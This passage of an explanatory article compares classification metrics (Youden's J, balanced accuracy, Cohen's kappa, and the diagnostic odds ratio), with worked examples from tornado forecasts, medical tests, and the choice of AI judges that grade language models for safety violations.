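Doctors face the same choice with new blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, which measure a protein called p-tau217. *Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to set a cut-point, which is to compare the blood results with brain scans and take the value where J is highest. Hazan and colleagues point out that a single cut-point forces a yes or no even where the results of people with and without the disease overlap. An alternative is to use two cut-points, for example one that finds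 95% of people with the disease and one that clears 95% of those without it, and to send everybody in between for further tests. In one study the paper cites, 13.5% to 41% of participants fell in between, depending on how strict the cut-points were.

Choosing a threshold by J also sets how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that this ratio matches what decision makers want. A more practical problem is that the highest point on a measured curve is partly due to chance, so Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measuring J on another.

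### More than two classes

With several classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of each class's sensitivity. A trivial classifier gets one class entirely right and the others entirely wrong, so it scores one divided by the number of classes. In the heart recordings, which had four kinds of beat, calling every beat normal gives 89.81% accuracy but only 25% balanced accuracy.

J extends less neatly to more than two classes. Researchers usually calculate J for each class against all the others together and then take the average. Collot and colleagues write that this average is a linear function of balanced accuracy, which is true when the classes are the same size but not in general. For example, suppose three classes have 100, 100 and 800 cases. One classifier is perfect except that it puts the whole first class into the second, and another is perfect except that it puts the whole third class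 into the second. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.667, but their average J's are 0.63 and 0.37, because the second classifier puts 800 false positives in the second class. Researchers therefore have to say which of the two measures they mean when there are more than two classes.

Collot and colleagues also warn that balanced accuracy gives a very rare class the same weight as a common one. In a four-class problem, a single wrong label in a class with ten test cases changes balanced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

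### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Most of the arguments so far treat J as a measure of skill in general. Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue for it from a particular job. Developers often want to know which of two language models breaks a safety rule more often. They have an AI judge label a sample of responses from each model, and they compare the shares that it flags. If a model's true violation rate is x, the expected share of flagged responses, y, is

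y = sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x) = false positive rate + J × x.

This is a straight line with slope J, so the difference between two models' measured rates is J times the difference between their true rates. Judge A, which had a J of 0.61 and a false positive rate of 14.5%, would flag about 20.6% of the responses of a model that breaks the rule 10% of the time, and 17.6% for a model that breaks it 5% of the time. Both measured rates are far too high, but they are in the right order, and the true difference of five points appears as 3.1 points. Judge B, with a J of 0.49, would show a difference of 2.5 points. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the judge with the highest J.

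They tested this in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Each model had a random violation rate between 1% and 50%. The judges labelled a sample of responses from every model (200 per model according to the main text, 2,000 according to the appendix), and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Each judge also labelled a test set with known answers, and each measure was used to select the judge that scored highest on that set. The measures included F1 for violations only and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

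| Measure | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The simulation's design favors balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of their judges have a negative J and tend to put the models in reverse order. Seven in eight scenarios include at least one such judge, and in one in eight all three judges have a negative J. Only 13% of the simulated judges have a J as high as judge B's. A developer would normally choose between judges that all work fairly well and have values of J much closer together than the simulated ones. A measure can do well in the simulation by rejecting very poor judges, so its success there is only weak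 evidence that it can choose between A and B.

Collot and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they made violations rarer in the test set, reducing them from 30–70% of cases to 0.5–5%. The loss from choosing by accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly. This fits how accuracy is calculated, since at low prevalence it depends almost entirely on specificity.

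### Sampling noise

The shrinkage itself does little harm. With unlimited responses, any judge with a positive J would put the models in the right order, and a developer who knows a judge's J and false positive rate can recover the true rate from x = (y − false positive rate)/J. Some judges are more useful than others because samples are finite and because the amount of random noise also depends on the judge.

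A flagged share y, measured on n responses, has a standard error of √(y(1 − y)/n). At the violation rates that matter here, a judge that raises more false alarms has a higher y and so more noise. Its ability to tell two models with similar violation rates apart therefore depends on the ratio

J / √(y(1 − y)).

Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92, all rounded to two decimal places.

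| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Ratio when 8.3% of responses are violations | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Ratio when 2% are violations | 1.65 | 1.71 |

Judge A is better at the test set's violation rate of 8.3%, consistent with its J, but judge B is better at 2%. The order changes at about 6.4%.

The ratios are also much closer together than the values of J. The number of responses a judge needs to reach a given reliability is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. B needs about 2.5% more responses than A when the violation rate is 8.3%, and A needs 7% more than B when the rate is 2%. If only J mattered, B would need 55% more than A. With 2,000 responses from each of two models whose violation rates are 1% and 3%, A would put the models in the right order about 85% of the time and B about 86%.

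Noise matters more in another example that Collot and colleagues use to support balanced accuracy. One judge finds 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses, so its J is 0.225. The other finds 20% and wrongly flags none, so its J is 0.20. They prefer the first judge. But at the 20% violation rate of their test set, the ratio of J to the standard deviation of a single verdict is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the first would need about a third more responses to order two models equally well. It would be the better judge only if more than 62% of responses were violations.

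Multiplying the ratio by √(x(1 − x)), which is the same for every judge at a given violation rate, gives the ordinary correlation between the judge's answers and the true labels, each coded 0 or 1. This is the Matthews correlation coefficient, and its square is Doolittle's 1885 measure. So to compare models with similar violation rates, a developer should choose the judge with the highest correlation at roughly that rate. J is a good substitute when the judges raise false alarms about equally often.

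All of this assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since some AI judges favor responses from their own model family. Such a bias can easily outweigh the differences between judges. If judge A wrongly flagged 15% of one model's acceptable responses and 12% of another's, this alone would create a difference of nearly three points in their measured rates, about as large as the difference judge A measures between models whose true rates are five points apart.

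### Few positives, wide margins

Balanced accuracy gives half of the weight to the rare class, for which there are few cases to measure. The standard error of J is

√( sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/P + specificity × (1 − specificity)/N ),

where P and N are the numbers of actual positives and negatives. Stephenson applies this to Finley's forecasts and gets about 0.07, so a 95% confidence interval for his J is roughly 0.52 ± 0.14. The 51 tornadoes account for 99.8% of the variance, and adding more quiet days would make almost no difference. To halve the margin, Finley would have needed about 204 tornadoes, which at his prevalence means some 11,200 forecasts. His balanced accuracy has a margin of about 7 percentage points, ten times the margin of his accuracy.

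The margins are wider still for the separate periods:

| Period | Tornadoes | J | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 13 | 0.41 | ± 0.27 |
| April, 8-hour | 14 | 0.77 | ± 0.22 |
| May, 8-hour | 14 | 0.57 | ± 0.26 |
| May, 16-hour | 10 | 0.26 | ± 0.28 |

Finley's J was highest in April, whereas his baseline-adjusted accuracy was higher for the eight-hour forecasts for May. But the difference in J between the two periods, 0.20, has a margin of error of about 0.34, so the record isn't enough to conclude that he was more skilful in April.

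The same goes for the two AI judges, which had only 83 violations to find. A leads B by 0.12 in J, but if the judges' errors were independent, the margin on that lead would be 0.14, and B could be just as good. Since both judges labelled the same responses, the true margin may be smaller. If A had found every violation that B found, it would be about 0.09, and A's lead would be clear. Collot and colleagues could settle this by publishing how often the two judges gave a response the same label, as well as their separate totals. Deciding whether two tests really differ, which was Youden's second aim, therefore takes more than two values of J.

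The usual formulas are also unreliable in small samples. Shan simulated 5,000 data sets for each of many combinations of sample size and true J, and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. His benchmark was a bootstrap interval, which is calculated by re-estimating J on many random resamples of the data. With 20 ill and 20 healthy people, the benchmark interval contained the true J in 88% to 93% of data sets when J was 0.4, and practically never when J was 0.9. The benchmark adds about two successes and two failures to each group to stabilize the estimates, which keeps the estimated J below about 0.84 in groups of 20. Shan's own interval, which combines separate intervals for sensitivity and specificity, contained the true J in 92% to 96% of data sets at 0.4 and in over 99% at 0.9.

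Brodersen and colleagues proposed a Bayesian approach to balanced accuracy in 2010. They start by treating every sensitivity between 0 and 1 as equally likely, do the same for specificity, and update both using the counts. After TP hits and FN misses, sensitivity has a beta distribution with parameters TP + 1 and FN + 1. Combining it with the matching distribution for specificity gives a distribution for balanced accuracy. The mean of the sensitivity distribution is (TP + 1)/(TP + FN + 2), which is the estimate Stephenson recommends for small samples. It is the same as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the counts.

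For Finley, this method puts balanced accuracy between about 0.69 and 0.83 with 95% probability, almost the same interval as the standard formula gives. With fewer positives, the two methods differ sharply. If a classifier finds all four positives in a test set, the standard formula gives a sensitivity of 1 with a standard error of zero, while the Bayesian method puts the sensitivity between 0.48 and 0.99.

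## The case for Cohen's kappa

When positives are rare, Cohen's kappa is much more sensitive to false alarms than the Youden index, which hardly changes with their number. Twice as many false alarms would have cut Finley's kappa from 0.355 to 0.230. Kappa counts both false alarms and misses, as accuracy does, and compares their total with the number expected by chance.

### Finley against a random forecaster

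Two quantities go into kappa. Observed agreement is the share of cases in which forecast and outcome match, so for a classifier it is the accuracy. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the forecaster issued the same number of warnings but placed them at random. Then

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa's denominator is the largest possible gain over chance agreement, so a perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average.

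Finley's observed agreement was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 0.9661. He forecast a tornado 3.57% of the time, and tornadoes came in 1.82% of the forecast periods, so random warnings at the same rate would have correctly predicted a tornado in 0.06% of all cases. He forecast no tornado 96.43% of the time, and none came in 98.18% of periods, so random "no tornado" forecasts at the same rate would have been right in 94.68% of all cases. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.9474, so his kappa is (0.9661 − 0.9474)/(1 − 0.9474) = 0.0187/0.0526 = 0.355.

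Kappa is also the share of chance errors that a classifier avoids. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would make 147.4 errors on average, 98.2 false alarms and 49.2 misses. Finley made 95, which is 35.5% fewer. He avoided 27% of the false alarms (72 instead of 98.2) and 53% of the misses (23 instead of 49.2). *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that kappa is the harmonic mean of these two shares and the Matthews correlation coefficient is their geometric mean. Finley's correlation is 0.377. Since a harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric one, kappa can't be higher than the correlation for any classifier that does better than chance.

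The random forecaster is easier to beat than the forecaster who never warns, who would have made only 51 errors, so Finley has a positive kappa but a baseline-adjusted accuracy of −0.86. Never warning has a kappa of exactly 0, because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.982. Always warning also has a kappa of 0. Withdrawing half of his warnings at random would have raised Finley's accuracy but lowered his kappa to 0.264.

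Doolittle reached 0.355 in 1888 by applying Gilbert's correction for lucky hits to the correct "no tornado" forecasts as well. Murphy quotes his opinion that nobody should credit the result with "any scientific value". Taking chance out of mixed percentages, Doolittle wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". He had a point, because the correction changes what the 95 errors are compared with, but they are still a sum of misses and false alarms, each counting as one.

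### Two raters and no truth

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for a different problem, measuring how far two clinicians agree when they sort the same patients into diagnostic categories and nobody knows the right answers. As Banerjee and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa*, earlier researchers reported the share of patients on whom the raters agreed, although some agreement would occur even between raters whose judgments were unrelated. Cohen's chance term removes this chance agreement, and it allows one rater to use a category more often than the other.

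Since neither rater is the authority, the measure should not depend on which one is treated as the reference. Kappa stays the same when the two are swapped, whereas swapping Finley's forecasts with the outcomes would change his J from 0.523 to 0.271, which is PPV + NPV − 1.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters mark items as pass or fail and agree on 90% of them. Each rater passes 90% of the items, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If both raters pass everything, chance agreement is 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and kappa is undefined. Although these raters agree completely, we can't tell from their labels whether they would recognize a failure.

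Readers naturally ask what counts as a good kappa. Most of the answers go back to Landis and Koch (1977) and their paper *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They had data from two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had each sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. For discussing such values Landis and Koch offered a scale:

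| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and justified them only as benchmarks for that one example. The Winnipeg value is 0.208 before rounding, so whether it is slight or fair depends on the third decimal. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, researchers still usually translate kappa into these words, even though kappas from different studies can't be compared reliably. The words are no more reliable for classifiers. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Suzuki, 2006) gives an example in which the same test has a "substantial" kappa of 0.70 where half of the people are ill and a "slight"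 one of 0.07 where 1% are. Finley's 0.355 is "fair", but with only 51 tornadoes its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.45, which extends into "moderate".

### From raters to classifiers

*The Dutch Draw* (2022) describes scoring a classifier with kappa as treating the true labels as a second rater who is never wrong. This use of kappa is common. Delgado and Tibau note that two widely used machine learning packages, scikit-learn for Python and caret for R, include kappa. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures for medical data, cites a study that used it to compare an AI-assisted microscope's scores for the cancer marker HER2 with a gold standard.

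Delgado and Tibau also give the best argument for comparing classifiers by kappa, though they reject it. A doctor who reads that two colleagues have a kappa of 0.4 can't tell whether they mostly agree, because the value depends on how common each diagnosis is. Somebody who compares several classifiers on one test set doesn't have this problem, because the true labels are the same for all of them and only the differences between their kappas matter. Delgado and Tibau reply that a worse classifier can get the higher kappa even when the true labels are the same.

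Kappa also extends easily to more than two classes. Observed agreement is still the accuracy, and chance agreement is the sum, over all classes, of the share of cases that truly belong to the class times the share that the classifier puts in it. Murphy reproduces Clayton's 1889 table of 154 forecasts from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, each of which predicted fair weather, cloud, light rain, rain or snow. The forecasts were right 106 times, or 68.8%, and always forecasting "fair" would have been right 103 times, or 66.9%, so the baseline-adjusted accuracy is only 0.06. But a forecaster who issued the same mixture of forecasts at random would have been right 46.9% of the time, so kappa is 0.41.

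The two scores differ so much because they measure different things. If all errors are equally bad, the Blue Hill forecasts were hardly more useful than always forecasting fair weather. But they still contained a good deal of information, since the observatory forecast rain for 13 of the 17 periods in which it rained, and kappa takes this into account.

Kappa can distinguish between classifiers that have the same balanced accuracy. In the earlier example with classes of 100, 100 and 800 cases, the two classifiers had the same balanced accuracy, but their kappas are 0.71 and 0.11 because one got 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong and the other got 800 wrong.

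### How kappa relates to J

With two classes, kappa is J multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the classifier says yes. Suzuki writes kappa in terms of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and the link follows in a few steps. Let π be the prevalence and q the share of cases that the classifier predicts positive, so that

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

True positives make up π × sensitivity of all cases, and chance would produce πq. Substituting for q, the difference is

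π × sensitivity − πq = π(1 − π)(sensitivity − false positive rate) = π(1 − π)J.

True negatives exceed their chance level by the same amount, because with the row and column totals fixed, each extra true positive means one fewer false positive and one more true negative. Observed agreement minus chance agreement is therefore 2π(1 − π)J.

The denominator, one minus chance agreement, is the share of cases on which a random classifier would be wrong. It would miss π(1 − q) and raise false alarms on q(1 − π). So

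kappa = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)].

For Finley this is 0.0357 × 0.523/0.0526, which again gives 0.355.

If a classifier predicts as many positives as there are, q equals π, the factor is 1, and kappa equals J. When positives are the rarer class, kappa is below J for a classifier that flags too many cases and above J for one that flags too few. If positives are very rare, the factor is close to 2/(1 + q/π). Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as occurred, so his kappa was roughly a third lower than his J. Kappa also falls as the positive class gets rarer, because at a fixed sensitivity and specificity the false alarms make q many times larger than π.

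Kappa and J rank the two AI judges differently because of the factor. On the test set of Collot and colleagues, where 83 of 1,000 responses broke the safety rule, judge A flagged 196 responses and judge B flagged 116. A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but its factor is 0.62 and B's is 0.85, so B has the higher kappa, 0.42 against 0.38.

Kappa also sits between J and accuracy when it comes to choosing a threshold. Lowering a threshold takes in another small group of cases, and this raises kappa if the share of positives in the group exceeds

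π + kappa × (1 − 2π)/2,

where kappa is the value reached so far. If kappa is 0 the cut-off is the prevalence, as it is for J, and as kappa approaches 1 the cut-off approaches one half, as it is for accuracy. At Finley's values the cut-off is about 19%. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings, so issuing them raised his kappa although it lowered his accuracy. In the artificial scores for 2,000 cases, kappa is 0.71 at the strictest of the five thresholds, where accuracy is also highest, and 0.59 at the threshold with the best J.

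### The two paradoxes

Kappa has drawn complaints from people who study raters since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described two "paradoxes". The first is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a kappa close to zero. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a table of 125 people whom two raters sorted into positive and negative:

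| | Rater B: positive | Rater B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: positive | 118 | 5 |
| Rater A: negative | 2 | 0 |

They agree on 94.4% of the people, but chance agreement is 94.5%, so kappa is −0.02.

The second paradox concerns the direction of the disagreements. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases, saying yes together on 40 and no together on 20. If each rater says yes alone on 20 of the other 40, kappa is 0.17. If the first rater says yes alone on all 40, kappa is 0.29. The raters agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is higher when one says yes 80 times and the other 40. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves in general that, for a given observed agreement, kappa penalizes pairs of raters who use each category at the same rate.

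Both paradoxes come from the chance term. In 1993 Byrt and colleagues defined two indexes, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) set out in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. The prevalence index is the difference between the two kinds of agreement, joint yes and joint no, divided by the number of cases. The bias index is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the number of cases. A little algebra gives

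chance agreement = (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²)/2.

If nearly all the agreement is of one kind, the prevalence index is close to 1 or −1 and chance agreement is close to 1, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. If the disagreements mostly run one way, the bias index is larger, chance agreement is lower, and kappa goes up. For Finley the prevalence index is −0.946 and the bias index is 0.017, so his chance agreement is high almost entirely because quiet periods were common.

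Whether the first paradox is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Kappa is a poor measure of how often two raters will agree, but a reasonable measure of whether they can distinguish negatives from positives. Gwet's two raters would very probably give the next person the same label, despite a kappa of −0.02. But they agreed on none of the seven people whom either rater called negative, so the table contains no evidence that they can tell a negative from a positive.

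Gwet thinks kappa miscalculates chance agreement. Its chance term assumes that both raters guess on every case. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, critics find this unrealistic, since two experts may both say yes to most cases because they know most are positive, and kappa can discount the resulting agreement as chance.

### Repairs that bring back accuracy's fault

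Byrt and colleagues proposed a version of kappa that sets both indexes to zero, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. Chance agreement is then always one half, and the formula reduces to

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess on some cases and know the answer on the rest. Raters agree by chance when at least one of them guesses and the guess matches the other's answer. If a guess is equally likely to be yes or no, it matches half of the time. Gwet uses the evenness of the ratings to estimate how often raters guess. If p is the average share of cases that the two raters call positive, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when half of the ratings are positive and 0 when all of them are the same. Chance agreement is half of this, or 2p(1 − p). For the 125 people it is 5.4% instead of 94.5%, and AC1 is 0.94.

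The size of the change is easier to see by comparison with Scott's pi, a 1955 relative of kappa that assumes both raters use each category at the same rate. Scott's chance agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so Gwet's chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), equals Scott's chance disagreement.

Shankar and Bangdiwala compared several such measures and recommended a third alternative, Bangdiwala's B-statistic. It is the sum of the squares of the two counts of agreement, divided by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals.

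All three repairs give sensible values for raters who agree on nearly everything. Applied to tornado forecasts, they all repeat the mistake that Gilbert found in 1884:

| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| PABAK | 0.932 | 0.964 |
| AC1 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| B-statistic | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Kappa | 0.355 | 0 |

This is bound to happen with PABAK, which is accuracy on another scale and so always ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy. AC1 fails because Gwet assumes that a rater who doesn't know the answer in effect tosses a fair coin. An ignorant forecaster in 1884 would instead have said "no tornado" every time, and AC1 treats that uniformity as a sign of knowledge.

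*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares agreement measures on a million two-by-two tables and recommends AC1 and the G-index, which with two classes is the same as PABAK, over kappa. One reason it gives is that kappa varies too much when one of the four cells is nearly empty, for instance because one rater is more lenient than the other. That may be good advice for measuring how often two raters agree. With a rare class, though, the nearly empty cell is often the one that counts the hits, and a measure that hardly responds to it gives nearly the same score to a detector and to a rule that never detects anything.

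Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested avoiding the problem by reporting agreement on the positives and on the negatives separately. Positive agreement is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), the same formula as the F1 score, and negative agreement replaces TP with TN. Finley's forecasts score 0.371 and 0.983, while always forecasting no tornado scores 0 and 0.991, and the zero makes the trivial forecaster easy to spot. The drawback is that this method gives two numbers, and two classifiers can each be ahead on one of them.

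### Checking AI judges

Developers of language models now also use kappa to check whether one model can be trusted to grade another's output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends calculating kappa between human experts before comparing the grading model with them. If two experts can't apply the grading criteria consistently, a model that reproduces one expert's labels may only have learned that expert's habits.

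*PriorProof* (2026) presents an automatic measure of how novel the technique in a formal proof is. To test it, three raters each chose one proof from each of 76 pairs. The kappas between pairs of raters were 0.46, 0.55 and 0.55, and all three raters agreed on 49 pairs (64.5%). The automatic measure matched the majority on 53 pairs (69.7%). Because the order of the two proofs carries no meaning, chance agreement is about one half, so 69.7% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.39. This is somewhat lower than the kappas between raters, but since the raters disagree this often, some of the measure's apparent errors may not be errors. *PriorProof* therefore treats the raters' choices as a noisy target rather than the truth.

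*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting the legal issues from court rulings, provides another example of the first paradox. It reports agreement between ratings on several scales, using a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On legal language, where the ratings varied, kappa was 0.64 or 0.74 depending on the weights. On the form of the summaries it was −0.11, although the two ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart. Nearly all the summaries had received the same mark, which raised chance agreement to about 81%. Anyone who saw only the −0.11 would conclude that the raters contradicted each other. *Metric Hub* sensibly advises reporting percent agreement and a confidence interval next to kappa.

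*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters on every item, while most evaluations of AI agents use a changing pool of judge models or crowd workers, so the chance term describes the habits of a rater who doesn't exist. This is a good objection to using Cohen's kappa for agreement within a pool. Versions such as Fleiss's allow many raters. The objection has less force when a developer compares a whole pipeline's final verdicts with one fixed set of reference labels, because the pipeline can then count as a single rater. *Judging the Judges* (2024) objects instead that Cohen's chance term lets the two raters have different habits, and contrasts kappa with Scott's pi for that reason. The choice between the two rarely matters much. Scott's pi is 0.353 for Finley and 0.36 for judge A, whose kappa is 0.38.

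Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose a judge. They say that kappa measures whether two annotators are consistent with each other, whereas a developer wants to know whether the judge is right, and that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known".

Their conclusion is easier to defend than that reason for it, because J, the measure they prefer, also corrects for chance. Finley had 26.2 more hits than expected by chance. J divides this number by 50.1, the most extra hits that a perfect forecaster could have had. Kappa divides it by 73.7, half the errors that a random forecaster with Finley's 100 warnings would have made. The first divisor depends only on the weather, while the second also depends on how often Finley chose to warn. That dependence makes sense when he is one of two raters on an equal footing, but it is harder to justify when the other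 "rater" is the record of what happened. In many evaluations of AI judges, however, the supposed ground truth is a set of labels from people who disagree with one another about as often as the raters in *PriorProof*. The judge and the labels are then closer to being two raters than Collot and colleagues allow.

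## The case for the diagnostic odds ratio

Kappa stays the same when forecasts and outcomes swap places, and so does the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). But kappa changes with prevalence even if sensitivity and specificity do not, and the DOR doesn't. It is the product of the two correct counts divided by the product of the two kinds of error:

DOR = (TP × TN)/(FP × FN).

Finley's DOR is (28 × 2,680)/(72 × 23), or 45.3. A forecaster who warns equally often whether or not a tornado is coming has a DOR of 1. A value below 1 means that reversing the forecasts would improve them. The DOR has no upper limit.

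### Three routes to 45.3

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Finley warned of 28 tornadoes and missed 23, so when a tornado was coming, the odds of a warning were 28/23, or 1.22. When none was coming, they were 72/2,680, or 0.027. The DOR is the first figure divided by the second:

DOR = [sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] / [false positive rate/(1 − false positive rate)].

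Grouping the cases by forecast gives the same number. The odds of a tornado were 28/72, or 0.39, after a warning and 23/2,680, or 0.0086, after a forecast of no tornado. In terms of the predictive values,

DOR = [PPV/(1 − PPV)] / [(1 − NPV)/NPV].

The DOR is also the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, which compares how often a "no" comes before a tornado with how often it comes before a quiet period. Finley's ratios were 21 and 0.463, and 21 divided by 0.463 is again about 45. The two ratios set the limits of the range of costs over which his forecasts beat a constant answer, so the DOR measures the width of that range, as the upper limit divided by the lower.

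Odds ratios are easy to misread. Finley's value of 45 means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a warning as after no warning. CAWCR explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm, but those odds were 28 to 72. The ratio of probabilities was smaller than the odds ratio, since a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning as after no warning.

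Statisticians calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the DOR, which has a standard error of

√(1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN).

For Finley's forecasts, the standard error of the log DOR is 0.306. The logarithm of 45.3 is 3.81, so the 95% interval runs from 3.21 to 4.41 on the log scale, or from about 25 to 82 as a DOR. The smallest counts contribute the most variance. His 28 hits and 23 misses account for 85% of it, and his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado account for less than 0.5%.

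### Why epidemiologists like it

Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, recommend the DOR for comparing medical tests. Often one test has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. Accuracy combines the two measures using weights that depend on prevalence, while the DOR combines them into a single number without that dependence. If tornadoes had been ten times as common and Finley's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, his hits and misses would both have been ten times as numerous, and the DOR would not have changed because it depends on their ratio.

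Suzuki prefers the DOR to accuracy and kappa for the same reason. The test whose kappa dropped from 0.70 to 0.07 as the disease became rarer had a DOR of 36 throughout.

In practice, a change in prevalence often comes with a change in the kind of cases, which changes the DOR. If Finley's record had included another thousand winter days that he correctly called quiet, his DOR would have risen from 45 to 62, but his J only from 0.523 to 0.530. Glas and colleagues similarly warn that a medical test's DOR probably depends on how severe the disease is in the patients studied.

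Glas and colleagues also think the DOR is easier to understand than J, because epidemiologists already use odds ratios to measure how strongly an exposure, such as smoking, is associated with a disease. This is the weakest part of their case, because J is simpler to calculate and people misread odds ratios even when they are familiar with them.

A better argument is the link to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several variables. The model makes the logarithm of the odds of the outcome a sum of terms. With a single test, coded x = 1 for a positive result and x = 0 for a negative one, it is

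log odds of disease = α + βx.

The odds are e^α after a negative result and e^(α + β) after a positive one. Their ratio, the DOR, is therefore e^β. For Finley's data, α is −4.76 and β is 3.81.

When a model includes several tests, each has its own β, and e^β is that test's DOR with the other variables held fixed. Glas and colleagues illustrate this with a general-practice model that predicts whether a patient has an abnormal heart rhythm. The conditional DORs are 3.0 for palpitations, 2.2 for shortness of breath, and 1.6 each for being male and for taking heart medication. Under this model, a 60-year-old man with none of the other signs has a 30% chance of an abnormal rhythm. Palpitations triple the odds, which raises the chance to 56%. Researchers can therefore estimate what a test adds to what the doctor already knows. The DORs hold only for that set of variables, so adding another requires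 refitting the model.

### One curve for each value

On the ROC plot, all the points with the same DOR lie on one smooth curve from the bottom left corner to the top right. If x is the false positive rate, the curve is

sensitivity = DOR × x/(1 − x + DOR × x).

A test follows such a curve exactly when the scores of the ill and of the healthy both have logistic distributions with the same spread s. The logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than the normal. In each group, the odds that a score exceeds a threshold t are then e^((mean − t)/s). Dividing the odds for the ill by the odds for the healthy removes t and leaves e^(difference in means/s), so the DOR is the same at every threshold. J, accuracy and kappa all change with the threshold.

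If the DOR is the same at every threshold, it also determines the area under the ROC curve. Glas and colleagues give an area of 0.85 for a DOR of 13 and 0.90 for a DOR of 24. Finley's DOR of 45.3 would correspond to an area of 0.93, but only if his judgments, expressed as graded scores, had kept the same DOR at every threshold. A single yes-or-no table can't show whether they would have.

Real scores follow the curve only roughly. In the artificial scores for 2,000 cases, the DOR is 92 at the strictest of the five thresholds, then 71, 75, 75 and 79 as the threshold falls. Glas and colleagues show that for several other distributions too, the DOR is fairly constant in the middle of the curve and rises steeply towards both ends. The DOR is therefore a bad guide for choosing a threshold. Here it is highest at the strictest threshold, which misses 44 of the 200 positives, and with normally distributed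 scores it would keep rising as the threshold became more extreme.

### Three scans for ovarian cancer

Glas and colleagues apply the DOR to a study of 280 patients with suspected ovarian cancer, which compared three kinds of scan for finding metastases in the lining of the abdomen. Not every patient had all three scans. Surgery and tissue samples established which patients had metastases. The accuracy and J below are calculated from the counts behind their figures.

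| Scan | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 69% | 93% | 87.0% | 0.62 | 31 (15–67) |
| CT | 92% | 81% | 84.0% | 0.73 | 51 (17–151) |
| MRI | 95% | 80% | 83.4% | 0.75 | 77 (18–340) |

Ultrasound has the highest specificity and accuracy, while MRI has the highest sensitivity, J and DOR. Glas and colleagues write that a quick comparison of the DORs would have shown that MRI performs best here.

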